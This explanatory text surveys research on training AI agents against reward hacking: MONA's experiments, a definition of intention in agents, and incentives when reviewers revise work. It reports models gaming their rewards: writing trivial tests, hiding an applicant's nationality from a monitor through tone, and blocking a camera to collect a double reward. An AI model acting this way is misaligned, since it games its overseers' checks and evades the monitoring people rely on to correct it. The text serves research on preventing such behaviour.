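An agent that alters a test normally gets its reward later, when the program passes. Under MONA, the later pass doesn't add to the reward for the alteration. Auditors who rely on penalties have to catch enough alterations that altering tests lowers the agent's expected reward. MONA can work even if the overseer catches none, as long as altering a test doesn't look better to the overseer than leaving it alone.

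Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded for valid and correct tests, but nobody checked whether they were thorough. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

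In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than anyone could without knowing the nationality, though the monitor almost never penalised it. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without the forbidden information, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

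The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera's view and then pushed both boxes in for a double reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box.

MONA depends on keeping later results out of the approval. When the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, the model in training again learned to hide nationality in its summaries.

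The main drawback is that MONA can exclude better methods along with worse ones. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. No human overseer would have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues reply that overseers can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced or carried out themselves. An overseer could also ask a research team or a prediction market for a forecast. But traders in such a market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score without revealing why. The overseer would then approve the summary because of the forecast, without knowing that it broke the rules.

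MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that simply listed the expected answers. A fund-raiser's false letter is a single step too, and MONA would deter it only if the overseer objected to its contents. Under MONA, an agent still has a reason to make its actions look good to whoever approves them.

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of early 2025 and to improve monitoring first, because they thought people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They also warned against using a weak monitor as a training signal, because the agent may learn to hide its reward hacking instead of stopping it.

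### Testing for intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that might measure what an agent was trying to do, which neither approval nor a path-specific objective does. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent as the one it took.

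They illustrate it with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob and the garage is worth 20, so the fire leaves him 80 better off than doing nothing. If he were certain to get the money anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would not start the fire. He therefore intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would start the fire as before, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

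The general version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. The agent intended a set of outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller set would do. The restriction to the smallest set deals with people who act for several reasons. Someone might give to charity to help others, to impress friends and to save tax, and would keep the money if only one of these reasons applied. Guaranteeing all three benefits would make the gift pointless, so the donor intended all three. The charity's newsletter, which also arrives, is not part of the smallest set.

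This definition separates the two bomber pilots. If the civilians were going to die anyway, the pilot who wants to demoralise the enemy would no longer need to fly, but the pilot who wants to destroy the factory still would. The definition handles the man on the footbridge less well, because it counts his death as a side effect. Guaranteeing his death would not stop the trolley, so the bystander would still have a reason to push him. The older doctrine of double effect has the same weakness. A modeller could avoid this by treating the collision and the death as a single event, but then the verdict depends on how the modeller divides up events.

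The definition also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues conclude that the nephew who ran over his uncle did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he believed the pedestrian was someone other than his uncle. This conclusion depends on his mistake about the pedestrian's identity, not on his loss of control. The climber whose grip gives way makes no decision, so there is nothing to apply the definition to.

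An AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues add a test based on behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. In one video game, an agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far end kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin right in front of it, so getting the coin was evidently not its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course.

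The test is harder to apply to language models, because a prompt meant to fix one outcome can change something else as well. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More plausibly, the extra sentence made clear what the instructions were for, or changed how the model weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

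The definition can separate an agent's means from side effects if an observer can fix one outcome at a time and knows how the agent represents its situation. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the definition when the agent always does as well as possible, however the situation changes, and departs from an alternative only when it gains by doing so. Real agents meet these conditions only roughly. A scorer would also need a record of several runs in different circumstances.

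The definition does help explain what a path-specific objective achieves. Ward and colleagues show that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that outcome, to its reward. This is also the condition for having an incentive to control something. The recommender's path-specific objective therefore gives an agent that maximizes it no reason to intend a change in the reader's tastes.

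### Paying for work that others revise

Outcome rewards have a further problem when other people or programs correct the work before it is scored. If reviewers fix an analyst's careless report, a scorer who sees only the final version can't tell whether the analyst was careful. In *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, Ye (2026) works out when an employer should reward the process instead.

In the model, a report can be right or wrong, and careful work makes the analyst's first report more likely to be right. Call the increase Δ. Reviewers then revise the report. Let S be the probability that a correct first report leads to a correct final one, and R the probability that review repairs a wrong first report. An employer who pays a bonus when the final report is correct gives the analyst a reason to be careful, because care raises the chance of the bonus by

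Δ(S − R).

The better the reviewers are at repairing mistakes, the smaller this becomes. An employer may instead have both the first and final reports, without ever learning which was right, and pay a bonus when they agree. Care then raises the chance of the bonus by

Δ(S + R − 1).

If both quantities are positive, agreement gives the stronger incentive when R is above one half. When reviewers usually correct mistakes, a report they leave unchanged was probably right. If they just copy the first report, the two versions always agree, so agreement is no evidence that the report was right.

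Suppose care raises the analyst's accuracy from 60% to 90% and costs the analyst $90 worth of effort, and review preserves 95% of correct reports. The table gives the smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile.

| Wrong reports that review repairs | Bonus for a correct final report | Bonus for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 dollars | 2,000 dollars |
| 50% | 667 dollars | 667 dollars |
| 80% | 2,000 dollars | 400 dollars |

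An employer who could check the first report against the truth would need to offer only 300 dollars, whatever the reviewers did. Ye proves that no record of the later review can provide a stronger incentive than this check.

Ye's "process evaluation" uses only the first and last reports, so it is much narrower than marking each step. But the same problem could arise when one AI agent drafts a program and others correct it before the tests run. If the later agents repair most mistakes, a passing test is poor evidence that the first agent worked carefully, and rewarding that agent for the pass would do little to teach it to be careful.

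Ye assumes that the analyst's effort affects the later review only by making the first report more or less accurate. An agent that also writes a persuasive explanation might convince reviewers to leave its mistakes uncorrected, and a bonus for agreement would then reward persuasion as well as care.
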